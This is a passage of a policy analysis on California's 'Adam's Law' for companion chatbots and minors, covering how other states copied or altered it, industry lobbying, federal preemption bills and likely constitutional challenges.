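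The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, uses the same liability language, but it wasn't on the August list of bills that had passed a chamber. A5607 isn't certain to pass either. One Republican on the committee voted against it and another abstained. A Democrat who voted for it said she had reservations, and members were unsure about its geographic scope.

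A second New Jersey bill, A4732, is much shorter. It would require operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The bill repeats the definition in New York's 2025 law almost word for word, including the three features that a system must have to count as a companion. Like New York's law, it also counts affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners as operators. National Law Review's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026) describes it as one of five AI bills introduced on the same day in March. Another, A4730, would cover any business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers, and would make failing to disclose the AI a violation of the state's Consumer Fraud Act.

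The third proposal, A5272, sounds closer to Adam's Law because its title refers to "safety requirements" for operators of AI companions. FastDemocracy's *A 5272* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 15 June and referred to the Assembly's science and technology committee. LegiScan's *NJ S4474* (2026) lists S4474 as its Senate counterpart. Legislators introduced both bills while SB 1119 was still changing, so anything they borrowed from California came from SB 243 or an early draft of SB 1119.

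### Michigan, Pennsylvania and the bills that failed

Outside California and New York, only two bills on Gluck and Fryc's August list had passed one chamber and were still pending. The list included no bills from Massachusetts or Ohio.

Michigan's Senate passed SB 760 in April, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. The bill would require providers to verify users' ages and limit the features they can offer to children. The attorney general and harmed individuals could enforce it. The Future of Privacy Forum's November tracker does not mark the bill as covering risk assessments, outside audits, parental tools or crisis protocols. The bill will lapse at the end of December unless the House passes it.

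| Proposal | Where it stands | Outside audit | Age rule | Parental notice or controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law, for comparison | Enacted | Every two years | Determine age, or protect everyone | Controls required; notice of a suicide threat optional |
| New Jersey A5607 | Passed one Assembly committee in October; alive until January 2028 | No, but the provider must assess risks monthly | The official summary mentions no age check | The official summary mentions neither |
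| New Jersey A4732 | Passed one Assembly committee in March; alive until January 2028 | No | No | No |
| Michigan SB 760 | Passed the Senate in April; lapses at the end of December | No | Verify age | No |

Michigan's age rule is the closest match in the table, but the state's Senate passed it five months before Newsom signed Adam's Law. Colorado and Georgia also acted before California did. Tobey and colleagues point out that Georgia's law mostly relies on a knowledge trigger but also requires operators to estimate ages by commercially reasonable methods when this is proportionate to the risk that users will reach sexually explicit features.

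Pennsylvania's SB 1090, sponsored by a Republican senator, had passed only the Senate by August. It would require reminders for minors every three hours, similar to those in SB 243. Pennsylvania's two-year session ended on 30 November and pending bills lapsed, so supporters would have to reintroduce SB 1090 in 2027.

Gluck and Fryc also list bills in Hawaii, Maine, Maryland, Oklahoma, Utah and Washington that passed at least one chamber but had not become law by August. Several of these states had other chatbot laws by then, so a bill's failure doesn't necessarily mean that the legislature rejected the idea. The failure was clearer in Arizona, where Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, vetoed the state's bill in June.

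As of early December, no 2027 bill seems to combine California's age checks, risk assessments and outside audits. That means little so far, because most legislatures reconvene in January. SB 243 suggests that a copy could appear quickly. Newsom signed that law in October 2025, and Washington's legislature was considering a similar bill by 9 January 2026.

### How SB 243 spread, and what changed on the way

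Washington's HB 2225 is the best example of another state following California on chatbots. Tulfo and Liu note that, like California's SB 243, it requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bars them from producing sexually explicit or harmful content. Axios reported in *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026) that the proposal also required operators to refer suicidal users to a hotline.

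Washington used California's SB 243 as a starting point and made it stricter. Its proposal banned "manipulative engagement techniques" that prolong a child's emotional relationship with a chatbot, which SB 243 did not. The enacted law requires reminders for minors every hour, instead of every three hours as in SB 243. Operators must also keep chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to users of any age.

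Other states made it weaker. McQue reports that chatbot bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely followed SB 243, which consumer advocates regard as friendly to industry. Oregon's legislature combined California's exceptions with New York's narrower definition. A group of similar bills then appeared elsewhere. In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska and found that they had much the same structure as Oregon's, with three differences that favored companies:

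- All but Georgia's exempted chatbots that sit inside another service, which could let off some of Google's and Meta's.
- They restricted lawsuits by harmed users, in some cases leaving enforcement entirely to the attorney general.
- They were careful about when duties toward children began. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor.

By August, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho had enacted their bills, and Nebraska had passed a different one. Legislators amended some of the bills after March, and Colorado's, for example, ended up with a duty to estimate users' ages. Still, four of the six bills based on the common text became law, which is a good record and much better than that of Adam's Law so far.

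According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut's law forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. That test is very close to the one in AB 1064, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025. Connecticut's drafters may have arrived at the wording independently, but if they took it from California, they used the vetoed bill rather than the one Newsom signed.

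Many provisions of Adam's Law are now so common that their presence in another state's law is not evidence that the state copied California. Tobey and colleagues found rules on sexual content and emotional manipulation in most of the twelve states' laws, and listed parental controls among the usual duties toward minors.

### What happened to California's earlier laws?

California has a mixed record of setting national standards in other fields. It passed the country's first comprehensive consumer privacy law in 2018, and about twenty states now have one. Most of them followed a simpler law that Virginia passed in 2021, which businesses found less burdensome and which gave consumers no right to sue. If the same thing happens with chatbots, other states could follow Oregon's law and similar industry-backed measures instead of California's law.

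California's 2022 Age-Appropriate Design Code, which drew on a British code for children's online services, has spread more slowly. A federal judge blocked it before it took effect, but Maryland, Nebraska and Vermont passed design codes of their own, and New Jersey followed with its Kids Code in August 2026. Legislators in these states rewrote parts of the California law, partly to avoid having their own laws blocked. A state interested in Adam's Law might likewise wait to see whether anyone sues over it, then pass a different version.

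The most encouraging precedent is in laws on frontier AI, the most powerful general-purpose models. In 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. New York's governor then signed a law that Engine describes as closely aligned with it. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a third, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls this kind of imitation "a Sacramento effect with local flavor".

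Illinois added an annual outside audit of the largest developers, starting in 2028. IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* describes this as the first requirement of its kind. The Illinois law, SB 315, applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, the same threshold that Adam's Law uses for its audits until 2032. An Illinois legislator who wanted to audit chatbots could therefore point to a law the state already has. New York's Senate also passed a bill in 2026 that would require independent audits of high-risk AI systems, and Virginia ordered a study of organizations that would verify them.

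But only a handful of companies build frontier models, while hundreds may offer chatbots, and laws that ask many businesses to assess their own risks have fared worse. Colorado passed one in 2024 that required risk management programs and impact assessments for AI used in important decisions, and for a while it looked like a national model. Engine recounts how the legislature first delayed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one based on notice and disclosure, after a lawsuit that the federal Justice Department joined. Connecticut's broader AI bills also failed twice before the legislature passed a smaller one. This is discouraging for Adam's Law, since risk assessments and audits are what distinguish it. But voters worry more about children and suicide than about algorithms that screen job applications, so Adam's Law has a more popular cause than Colorado's law had.

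### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

In 2025, OpenAI wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI. According to Forlini, the company argued that state laws would cause confusion and cost too much to follow, and Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote approvingly of a federal moratorium on them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposed state AI laws.

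After Congress didn't pass a moratorium, OpenAI's Lehane switched to a plan he calls "reverse federalism". In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026), he said he wanted several big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard". He said that California and New York were going to regulate AI anyway, and that the only question was how. He took the idea from the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws, which privacy advocates widely considered giveaways to companies. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time because they would help win back public trust.

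Lehane was talking about frontier AI laws, but OpenAI's work on SB 1119 fits the same plan. Ann O'Leary worked directly with the bill's three authors, and a person familiar with the talks told Forlini there were "moments of intense negotiation". OpenAI says its role is to educate lawmakers, for example about how chatbots differ from social media, which has endless scrolling. Child safety could also help the company in Republican states, where Lehane suggested AI laws might put more emphasis on children than the ones he had worked on in Democratic states.

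New York hasn't followed California so far. For reverse federalism to work on chatbots, New York's law should have looked like California's, but Hochul signed one that bans a list of features. She might still bring the two laws closer through later amendments. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* mentions such amendments as a possibility for all of the state's 2026 AI bills, and the frontier AI law Hochul signed was an amended version.

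Anthropic has the opposite strategy for frontier AI, which *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026) summarizes as each state exceeding the last. The company endorsed California's SB 53, then backed stronger bills in New York and Illinois. It also supports a Massachusetts proposal to make leading AI companies hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's state and local policy work, told Politico that transparency and self-reporting were no longer sufficient.

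On this view, Adam's Law would be a minimum for other states to improve on. They might restore the annual audits that California's legislature dropped, or make it compulsory to notify a linked parent. That would protect children better than if all fifty states used the present text, but it would give companies more rules to keep track of. The two strategies can lead companies to support the same law, as both companies did in Illinois. Anthropic has less at stake in rules for children, since Claude is for adults only. Its arguments about catastrophic risk don't show that it would spend money on stricter chatbot laws.

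### Should a regulated company help write the template?

Nathan Calvin, who runs state affairs for the advocacy group Encode AI, has fought OpenAI over several bills. He told Politico that the company had consistently worked to weaken SB 53 and its stricter predecessor, and had watered down New York's frontier AI law by pressing Hochul to match California's. Calvin is not a neutral observer, since OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53, but he knows the negotiations well. He also told Politico he was pleasantly surprised that OpenAI had endorsed audits in Illinois, because he had expected it to push for a law without them.

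A spokesperson for Newsom rejected the idea that any one company had shaped his AI policy, calling it "a slap in the face" to the many people who had worked on the laws. That is a fair point about Adam's Law, which child safety advocates supported and the Senate passed unanimously. Legislators also need to learn from companies, for example about how a chatbot's memory works and which safeguards fail in long conversations.

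The problem is greater when other states copy the result. California's legislators heard from opponents of OpenAI's position and made trade-offs, some of which they may regret. Legislators in another state who copy the finished text also adopt those concessions, without having heard the arguments over them. The text leaves families unable to sue over a careless age check and lets an operator decide whether to warn a parent. Other states could adopt these provisions simply because they were already in the text.

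Critics have made similar complaints about the bills related to Oregon's. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project told Transformer that technology lobbyists supply whole bills and amendments, then use other groups to make it look as if there is local support. Google said it supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen any model bill, though Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance worried that legislators would pass something weak and believe they had fixed the problem.

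OpenAI and Google may want different templates. An exemption for chatbots inside other services would help Google and Meta, which can put theirs into search engines and social networks. It would help OpenAI much less, because most people use ChatGPT as a separate product. Adam's Law is broader and has no such exemption, so OpenAI probably has a commercial reason to prefer it to the rules Google wants. OpenAI's support for the law could still be sincere.

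### Will companies apply the rules everywhere?

Padilla told Tulfo and Liu that California was large enough to "set standards that can impact what's going on throughout the rest of the country". Companies could spread California's standards by applying them nationwide, even if no other state passed a similar law. Tokmakov thinks they will, because most software companies can't run a different product in each state and so must build one that meets the rules of the strictest state they can't avoid. He advises AI businesses on compliance for a living, which may incline him to see the strictest rule as unavoidable.

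The argument holds for some parts of Adam's Law but probably not for others. Suppose a companion app has a million child users across the country. About 12% of Americans live in California, so perhaps 120,000 of the children do. Before releasing a new version there, the company must assess its risks and take reasonable measures against them. If it releases the same version nationally, the other 880,000 children will benefit too, and the company will pay for only one assessment. The conduct rules have a similar effect, since training a chatbot not to flirt with children in California makes it less likely to flirt with children elsewhere.

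The time limits work differently. If the company applies the two-hour daily limit everywhere instead of only in California, it restricts all one million children rather than 120,000, and loses far more of their time and any money it makes from that time. Software can enforce the limit by state. Sports betting apps already check which state a customer is in, and New York's 2026 chatbot law covers only users physically in the state, so operators will need to know users' locations anyway.

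Age checks are even harder to extend beyond California. Under AB 1856, a company may request a device's age signal only if a law requires it. An operator that wanted to treat a 14-year-old in Ohio like one in California might have to find another way to learn her age.

Some companies have extended protections required in one place to users elsewhere, while others have not. Shortly before California's privacy law took effect, Microsoft said it would extend the law's main rights to customers nationwide. Many other companies added a section for California residents to their privacy policies without changing anyone else's rights. Before Britain began enforcing its children's code in September 2021, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube introduced more protective settings for teenagers in many countries, although they were also under political pressure in the United States.

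None of the companies that negotiated SB 1119 appears to have promised to apply its requirements nationwide, though it is early to expect that because most of the duties begin in July 2027. The big changes companies have made for children so far came before the law. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for children while families were suing it, and in January 2026 it settled several of their cases. McQue counts at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harms from chatbots. A company that fears a jury verdict in Colorado or Florida has a reason to protect children there whatever the state's chatbot law requires, so if its product is safer in 2027, California's law won't necessarily be the cause.

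Terms of service may provide clearer evidence. If a romance app's new terms set a two-hour limit for all "users under 18", rather than only "California users under 18", California's rule will have spread beyond the state.

### California's model and New York's

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that California's and New York's approaches could each be a model for other states when legislatures reconvene in 2027, as Levy reported. She told LaCasse that the two are the most comprehensive to date. She described California's as a governance framework and New York's as a set of categorical prohibitions.

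New York's approach is easier to copy than California's. It doesn't depend on two other statutes for its age rule or on a supply of qualified auditors, and a legislator can explain it in one sentence by saying that a chatbot may not pretend to be a child's girlfriend. It also suits a state that wants to act quickly, since the attorney general can enforce the bans without waiting years for audit reports. But a state that copied its list of bans would also copy the vagueness that Gluck criticizes.

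California's model requires more work from a state because someone has to read the audit summaries, and a small attorney general's office may not have the staff. It would be more practical for a large state with an experienced consumer protection office. The model also gives companies clearer instructions and a defense if they make a real effort to comply, which is probably why OpenAI could support it.

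Legislators in Washington and Oregon have shown that states don't have to choose one or the other. In 2027, legislators elsewhere may be most likely to copy a few parts of Adam's Law, such as the default time limits or the risk assessment before release, into a bill that otherwise looks like New York's or Oregon's. They are most likely to leave out the audit, unless they have Illinois's example in mind.

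## Could Congress or the courts stop the law from spreading?

Congress could override Adam's Law and similar state laws by passing its own statute. Courts could strike these laws down for violating the Constitution or conflicting with an existing federal statute. President Donald Trump's administration has spent a year discouraging states from regulating AI, but a president can't repeal a state law. The main federal attempts to override state AI laws, none of them a statute, have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November.

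### The executive order and its exception for children

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives federal agencies several ways to put pressure on states:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on it can lose some federal broadband money.
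- Agencies must consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal consumer law displaces state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.

The order also told two White House advisers to draft legislation that would preempt state AI laws, but not laws on "child safety protections". MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* calls this an explicit exemption for child safety measures. The exemption limits only what the advisers may propose to Congress, so the task force could still sue over Adam's Law, and the Commerce Department could still list it. The department must look for laws that unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information, and a critic could argue that Adam's Law does so through its audit summaries.

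But a federal lawsuit against a law named after a dead teenager would be politically awkward. The order may also have helped chatbot laws spread. MultiState found that frontier AI bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah had stalled or changed under federal pressure, while child safety measures advanced. Legislators who wanted to regulate AI without provoking the federal government had a reason to focus on companion chatbots.

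The pressure has had some effect. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat to broadband funding led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, even though the Commerce Department had missed its 90-day deadline for the list. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were "increasingly" regulating AI six months after the order.

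In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law". Colorado replaced its law before any court ruled on the federal challenge, so the case set no precedent.

The FTC's theory doesn't fit Adam's Law well, because a chatbot doesn't deceive a child by declining to flirt with her or diagnose her illness. The law's limit on chatbots claiming to be human makes them more truthful.

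### What the White House wants from Congress

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, shares several ideas with Adam's Law. It recommends that Congress require "commercially reasonable" age assurance for AI services that children are likely to use, and gives parental attestation as an example. California's age signal works in much the same way when a parent sets up the device. The framework also calls for parental tools to manage screen time and privacy, and for features that reduce the risk of self-harm.

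But the framework doesn't recommend audits. It also warns against ambiguous content standards and "open-ended liability". Those warnings could apply to California's rules on flattery and emotional reliance and to families' right to sue. A federal law built on the framework might look like Adam's Law without the audits, the right to sue or most of the conduct limits.

The framework also offers states less protection than the executive order. The order exempted state AI laws on child safety from the planned legislation. The framework would have Congress preserve "generally applicable" laws protecting children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. Those bans apply regardless of technology, while Adam's Law applies only to companion chatbots. California could cite another passage that preserves "particular laws to protect children", but that passage also concerns generally applicable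 laws.

In June 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for passing the Kids Online Safety Act, protections against unauthorized digital replicas, and federal age verification. Free speech groups objected. If such a deal covered state chatbot laws, it could give every state an age check while removing California's other protections.

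### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. They were seeking public comment before formally introducing it, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have preempted some state laws for three years.

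Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the most important parts of the 260-page draft for AI companies concerned frontier models, covering transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification. The draft did not target Adam's Law, since it had nothing on protecting children. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* quoted Obernolte's office as saying that he wanted to address that in separate legislation.

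The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Adam's Law also includes audits and incident reports, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists laws protecting minors among those the bill would preserve. The bill would also preserve rules for companies that deploy AI, and California regulates companion chatbots when a company makes them available to users. According to the summary, the sponsors mainly had in mind the frontier AI statutes of California, New York and Illinois.

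The FRONTIER Act would also make some audits much more public than California does. A large frontier developer would have to undergo an annual audit and publish a redacted report. If both laws were in force, the public could read an auditor's report on whether OpenAI was managing the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, but only the company's own summary of how well it protected children.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were drafting legislation that would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies. Without an exception for children, that legislation could override Adam's Law, which the FRONTIER Act would not do.

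### Federal bills on children and chatbots

The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, H.R. 7757, would regulate both social media and chatbots. On 29 June, its supporters brought it to the House floor under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) defines a chatbot broadly, as a consumer AI system that converses in natural language and responds in context. That definition would cover ChatGPT whether or not it meets social needs.

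The bill's chatbot title covers prohibited statements, disclosures and company policies, but has no section on audits, age checks or parental controls. Those requirements appear in its title on online platforms, which applies to services whose main purpose is sharing user-created content and so doesn't cover ordinary chatbots. The bill also generally defines a minor as someone under 17, so a 17-year-old protected by California's law would be an adult under the federal rules.

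The Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue (GUARD) Act is much stricter. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in October 2025. Their original text would bar companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18 and require them to verify the ages of chatbot account holders rather than rely on users' own statements. The bill would also make it a crime to offer chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from children or encourage them to kill themselves.

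| Bill | Age rule | Audit | Parental rules | Likely effect on Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act | No age check in the chatbot title | For user-content platforms only | Tools for user-content platforms only | Depends on its clause on state laws |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Verify every account holder's age | None | None, because children may not use AI companions | Would override California's choice to admit children to AI companions |
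| FRONTIER Act | None | Yearly, on catastrophic risk | None | Would leave it in place |

None of the three bills copies California's combination of rules. The Senate's CHATBOT Act would give parents more control than Adam's Law, through family accounts and parental consent for teenagers.

The KIDS Act's clause on state laws matters more to California than the act's chatbot rules. If Congress overrode every state law relating to chatbots and children, California would lose its audits, time limits and parental controls, and children there would be left mostly with some federal disclosures and bans on certain statements. Nearly all of Adam's Law would survive if Congress overrode only conflicting state laws, because an operator could make the federal disclosures and still obey California's rules.

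The GUARD Act would change how Adam's Law works in practice even without preempting it. The Act would require a romance app to exclude children, and Adam's Law doesn't require an operator to violate federal law, so the app would have few duties under Adam's Law beyond checking ages. It's less clear whether the Act would cover ChatGPT. Its original definition covered chatbots designed to encourage emotional interaction or companionship, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is designed for a different purpose. If OpenAI were right, Adam's Law would continue to govern how ChatGPT treated teenagers.

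### What changes in January

All these bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, but *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says Democrats are set to control both chambers by then.

That makes broad preemption less likely. In November, Trahan proposed rewriting the FRONTIER Act to use "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. If Congress applied the same idea to children's chatbots, federal rules would set a minimum that Adam's Law could exceed.

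Comparing a state law with a federal minimum would be difficult, and Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which was "more protective". Suppose Congress required operators to notify a linked parent of every credible suicide threat but did not require audits. California's law would be weaker on parental notice, which it makes optional, but stronger on audits. If the federal clause compared the laws as a whole, the result would be disputed, possibly through years of litigation. A clause that compared them one duty at a time would preserve California's audits and replace its optional notice with the federal requirement.

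Trump could also veto a bill that gave states this much freedom, since he has asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard. Democrats are unlikely to have the votes to override him, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A narrow law on children seems more likely than a general AI law, because both parties have sponsored bills on the subject. But the most likely result in 2027 is probably that Congress leaves state chatbot laws alone, at least while most of Adam's Law takes effect.

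### Who would sue over Adam's Law?

No court has ruled on Adam's Law, whose first duties begin in January, but California's other laws on children and technology have regularly drawn lawsuits. In October 2026, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’* (Bilyk, 2026) reported on a First Amendment challenge to AB 56, which requires mental health warnings on social media. A ruling on those warnings could affect the notices and reminders that Adam's Law requires chatbots to give children.

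NetChoice, a technology trade association, has brought several of the most important cases. Its members include Google, Meta and Amazon, which took part in the negotiations over Adam's Law and might be reluctant to challenge a law they helped shape. A companion app that makes its money from romance has more to lose and probably didn't take part in the negotiations. Adults who object to age checks could also sue.

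### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

A challenger would probably begin with California's fourteen conduct limits. If a chatbot's replies are protected speech, then a rule against simulating romantic interest or encouraging emotional reliance regulates speech by its content. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such rules. The state must then show that the rule serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws survive that test.

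In the best-known case on the question, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed and wrote that she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech. She also allowed Garcia's product liability claims where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas expressed in it.

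The ruling helps California, but less than some accounts suggest. Conway did not decide that chatbot output is never speech, and she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. Other courts don't have to follow her ruling, and no appeals court reviewed the question before the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

Companies can also reasonably argue that deciding how a model should respond is a form of expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that social media companies can engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett noted in a separate opinion that the answer might differ if a company let an AI system make those choices. A chatbot's reply is even further removed from human editing, since nobody at the company sees it before the user does.

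California may find it harder to answer a challenge based on users' free speech rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. It held that children have substantial free speech rights and that the state had not proved the games caused harm. A teenager could argue that she has the same right to an interactive romance story as to a violent game.

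California would reply that Adam's Law regulates how a product treats its user. Unlike a game, a chatbot can tell a particular child that it loves her, remember her answer and discourage her from going to bed. Some of the limits are easy to defend whatever a court thinks of chatbots, because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity or child sexual abuse material. Encouraging a particular child to harm himself is much closer to dangerous conduct than to a discussion of suicide. The rules on flattery and emotional reliance would be harder to defend, since they cover some harmless replies and the evidence of harm is weaker.

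New York's law would be harder to defend than California's because it bans anything a chatbot frames as a personal opinion. The state would struggle to explain why protecting a 16-year-old from harm requires stopping a chatbot from naming a favorite novel. California's narrower list and its reasonable measures standard would be legally safer for another state to copy.

### Do age checks burden adults?

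Adam's Law also affects adults, who may have to show that they are not children. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring age verification on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It held that adults have no constitutional right to avoid age verification for such material.

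*Paxton* makes California's position stronger than it was two years ago, but it doesn't settle the matter. The Court relied on the fact that children have no right to see the material the Texas law covers. Most conversations with ChatGPT are about subjects like homework, recipes or friends, which children have a right to discuss. A challenger would argue that *Paxton* applies only to age checks for pornography and that courts should apply strict scrutiny to age checks for general conversation.

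A later case supports that argument a little. In August 2025, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age verification and parental consent on social media while a challenge continued. The Court gave no reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but wrote, in an opinion no other justice joined, that the law was probably unconstitutional.

California can reply that its age rule doesn't keep adults out of anything. Many adults will pass the check without noticing, because their phones will send an age signal. An adult who refuses to prove her age could still use a chatbot with the child protections, if the operator offers one. This is a much smaller burden than losing access to a website.

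The case most likely to decide the issue concerns SB 976, the California social media law whose age standard Adam's Law borrows. NetChoice challenged SB 976 before its age checks took effect. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, which covers California and eight other western states, held that the challenge to the age checks was premature. It left most of the law in force, finding that NetChoice had not shown the limits on addictive feeds were invalid in general. But it blocked a rule that hid the number of likes from children by default, because that rule depended on the content the company displayed.

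SB 976's age checks begin on 1 January 2027, which removes the reason for calling the challenge premature. A company could then ask a court to block the checks, and a ruling in its favor would damage Adam's Law even if nobody had sued over chatbots. The holding on likes could also be used against some of California's chatbot limits, which depend on content too.

### Can a state make companies write about their own risks?

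The audit and risk assessment rules face a different free speech argument, that the state can't force a company to express opinions about its own product. The most relevant precedent concerns California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which required online businesses to report on how their services might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the danger. In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because the state was compelling companies to give opinions on controversial questions and using those companies to censor content indirectly.

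The same court blocked only part of the design code and sent most of the other provisions back to the trial judge, who had not examined them closely enough. It objected to judgments about content, so it didn't decide whether states may require companies to assess other risks.

Adam's Law could face a similar challenge because its risk assessment covers severe emotional harm. An assessment of whether a chatbot's stories about self-harm could hurt a 12-year-old looks a lot like the reports the court rejected. Keeping the assessment private may not protect the requirement in court, since the design code's reports were not public either.

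California could reply that Adam's Law concerns harm from using a product, regardless of what the child discusses with it. Without judging anyone's ideas, an operator can measure how often its chatbot fails to offer a crisis line or tells a child to stay online. States have long required companies to test dangerous products and keep records of the results. This reply is stronger for physical and financial harm than for emotional harm.

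The audit is easier to defend in court than the risk assessment because it examines compliance. A company has little constitutional interest in hiding, for example, that its time limit failed for 3% of child accounts. Courts usually give states more freedom to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a company's own products. But the auditor must also describe the operator's measures against risks to children, so a successful legal challenge to the risk assessment would weaken part of the audit.

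### Children's privacy, Section 230 and interstate commerce

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) overrides state laws that are inconsistent with it. It protects only children under 13, so operators can't use it to challenge state rules for teenagers. The Ninth Circuit also held in *Jones v. Google* (2023) that states may enforce rules that match the federal ones. Most of Adam's Law deals with subjects COPPA doesn't cover, such as flattery and time limits.

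Adam's Law could conflict with COPPA on one point. COPPA lets parents tell an operator to stop keeping their child's personal information, but Adam's Law requires operators to preserve some conversations after serious self-harm. If the mother of a 12-year-old asked an operator to delete everything, her request would prevail under the text that GovBuddy reproduces, which says Adam's Law "shall not be construed to require" an operator to violate federal law. A court would therefore not need to strike down the preservation rule.

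Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. Companies have used it to defeat many lawsuits over what people post on social media. But a chatbot's operator usually helps to create its replies, so they aren't entirely someone else's information. During arguments in a 2023 Supreme Court case about YouTube, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that, for this reason, Section 230 might not protect AI-generated content, but the Court did not decide the point.

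Operators would have a better argument if a user had written the character's description or supplied the harmful words. For example, a companion app's operator could blame the teenager who created a character that encourages self-harm. California would answer that the operator's model still wrote the replies, and that the duty to take reasonable measures concerns the operator's own conduct. It could add that requiring an age check or an audit doesn't treat the operator as the publisher of someone else's words.

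The last argument is that one state may not regulate commerce across the country. The executive order lists this among the grounds on which the federal task force should sue, and companies often complain that California's rules become everyone's rules. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a challenge to a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, though nearly all the farms were in other states. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it has large practical effects elsewhere.

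The pork ruling is very helpful to Adam's Law, which applies to chatbots available to users in California and treats local and out-of-state companies alike. OpenAI can give a child in Ohio a different product more easily than a farmer can raise a separate herd for California. States still can't discriminate against outside businesses, and most of the justices would still allow some challenges to laws whose burdens on commerce clearly exceed their benefits, but a challenger would struggle to show that about a child safety law.

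### Which rule is most exposed, and what would survive?

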